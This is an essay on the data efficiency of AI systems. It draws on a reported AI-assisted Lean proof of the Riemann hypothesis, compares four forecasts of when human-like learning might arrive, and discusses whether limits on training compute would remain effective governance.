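Proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, took much more human guidance. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began in a simpler mathematical setting and moved towards one where two ideas might work together. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Williams' *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), that is likely more Lean code than people have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the code proves the correct statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the proof.

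These results refute the claim that language models can't produce new ideas, and they didn't require scaling the models up a million times. They also undermine Bouchard's objection to AI that invents better AI, because a model that can find a new algorithm for 3-SAT can invent things. However, inventing a better learning algorithm may be harder, and tests of automated research have given mixed results.

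However, none of this required learning from little data. The models had read far more mathematics than any person could. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. An inefficient learner with a huge training set should be good at drawing on such a broad range of work.

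Mathematics also suits such a learner because finding a proof requires no new observations and a program can check each attempt, so a model can make as many attempts as its developer will pay for. A biologist testing a drug has to wait to see how patients respond, and a model that needed 1,000 times as many patients as a human researcher does would be of little use.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also shows how AI can work around a limited memory. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Even at 500 tokens a page, that comes to 125 million tokens, about 240 times the largest input the K2 Team used in training. No ordinary model could hold it all at once, so the AI had to rely on a written record. A formal library is an especially good record because the AI can use an earlier theorem without repeating or even understanding its proof.

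Sutskever's comparison of two students helps explain why an AI model's success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, so that it might write a brilliant proof and then handle an ordinary office task badly. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career and compares AI models to the first. But solving famous open problems goes well beyond reproducing practised techniques, so extensive training in one field seems to give models more originality in that field than the analogy suggests.

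### Four forecasts from the same gap

Byrnes, Bouchard and Patel accept that people often learn from less data than current AI, as does the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. The four disagree about what closing the gap would require.

| | What AI lacks | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | A fairly simple core algorithm | Probably 5 to 25 years, with a sudden jump at the end |
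| Bouchard | Solutions to several basic research problems | Less than a 1 in 5,000 chance before the end of 2034 |
| LessWrong post | A few familiar parts, such as world models and continual learning | Uneven but continuing progress |
| Patel | The ability to learn along the same curve as people | Automation of common office work before human-like learning |

Byrnes thinks that once a new kind of AI does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research and no more than two calendar years. If he is right, trends in today's models give little warning, because the new kind of AI may look like a toy until shortly before it overtakes everyone.

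Two comparisons he made in 2025 have not held up. He expected language models to remain research tools like search engines, which is no longer a fair description of their role in mathematics. He also used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight. But the first proof was huge and complicated, at 17 million lines. A short one may still exist, just as a simple learning algorithm may.

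Bouchard's forecast of a 1 in 5,000 chance of general AI over nine years is very confident. That is hard to reconcile with Bouchard's view that nobody can predict basic research, so it is impossible to tell whether general AI is 30, 60, 90 or 120 years away. If the chance per year stayed constant, general AI would take about 31,000 years to become more likely than not. Even someone who gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 120 years would, at a constant rate, have to allow about a 5% chance in the first nine years, which is 250 times Bouchard's figure. Bouchard could reply that researchers must solve several problems in turn, so early success is especially unlikely. That would justify a figure below 5%, but hardly one so far below it, especially after 2026.

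The LessWrong post finds that AI lacks no major idea. Its author attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons, inherited priors and the brain's size, and expects methods that researchers already know in outline to close the rest. He also argues that AI could automate jobs rapidly even if it always needed 100 times as much data as people. His view fits the state of AI in 2026 better than Byrnes's or Bouchard's, but nobody has yet combined those methods in a system that learns across many subjects for years, so he may be underestimating how much invention combining them will take.

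Patel's view allows for rapid automation even though he thinks people and AI models learn differently. He writes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". His argument for this from scaling laws is weaker than he suggests, but his economic forecast requires only that companies can afford the data for common tasks, which they evidently can.

### How much computation fast learning would need

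Some proposals for governing AI would limit or monitor large training runs, because these need expensive chips that governments can track. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Such rules work only if dangerous systems need a lot of computation.

Byrnes thinks they won't. He guesses that a brain-like AI could learn from scratch on one gaming graphics processor, using a thousandth of the computation that language models needed in 2022. A thousandth of Chinchilla's training computation is about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, which is about 1/17,000 of the European threshold. A processor doing 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would finish in about ten weeks.

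He bases his estimate of memory on what a person has learned. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that the brain has 100 trillion synapses but holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of a good gaming GPU. Allowing one byte per synapse would give 100 terabytes, 8,000 times as much.

The smaller figure may be right for storing what an adult knows, but learning can require much more capacity than storing the result. For example, a single small model kept most of the benefit of Kim and colleagues' eight-model ensemble. If the brain's spare capacity helps it learn quickly, a gaming GPU might be able to run a trained general AI but not train one.

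The LessWrong post reaches a similar conclusion. Most known ways to learn from less data use extra computation for planning, replay or imagined practice, so its author expects training to need at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best consumer processor. If so, limits on training compute would remain useful. He is much less confident about limits on running trained models.

Sutskever's history of the field gives some support to both sides. AlexNet, which began the deep learning boom in 2012, was trained on two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. A government that monitored only the largest data centres would have missed both inventions. But companies needed far more computation to turn the transformer into GPT-4, and Sutskever agrees that extra computation helps in building the best system. Compute limits are therefore more effective at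 slowing the use of an idea than at preventing its discovery.

If Patel is right, automation depends on a few very large training efforts, and governments could track purchases of expert data as well as chips. But Patel also cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months, and suggests this is because developers can train on the answers of a rival's public model. Limiting only the leading company's training run would therefore not stop others from acquiring many of the same abilities more cheaply soon afterwards.

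If Bouchard is right, compute limits aren't needed to protect against general AI in the next decade, though they could still be needed against more limited systems that can cause harm. If Byrnes is right, they would be nearly useless once someone published the algorithm, because he expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train such a system. Slowing development would then require restricting small experiments and open publication, which he thinks governments are very unlikely to do. Limits on large training runs could also encourage the search for his algorithm, since a company that can't buy more computation has a stronger reason to use what it has more efficiently.
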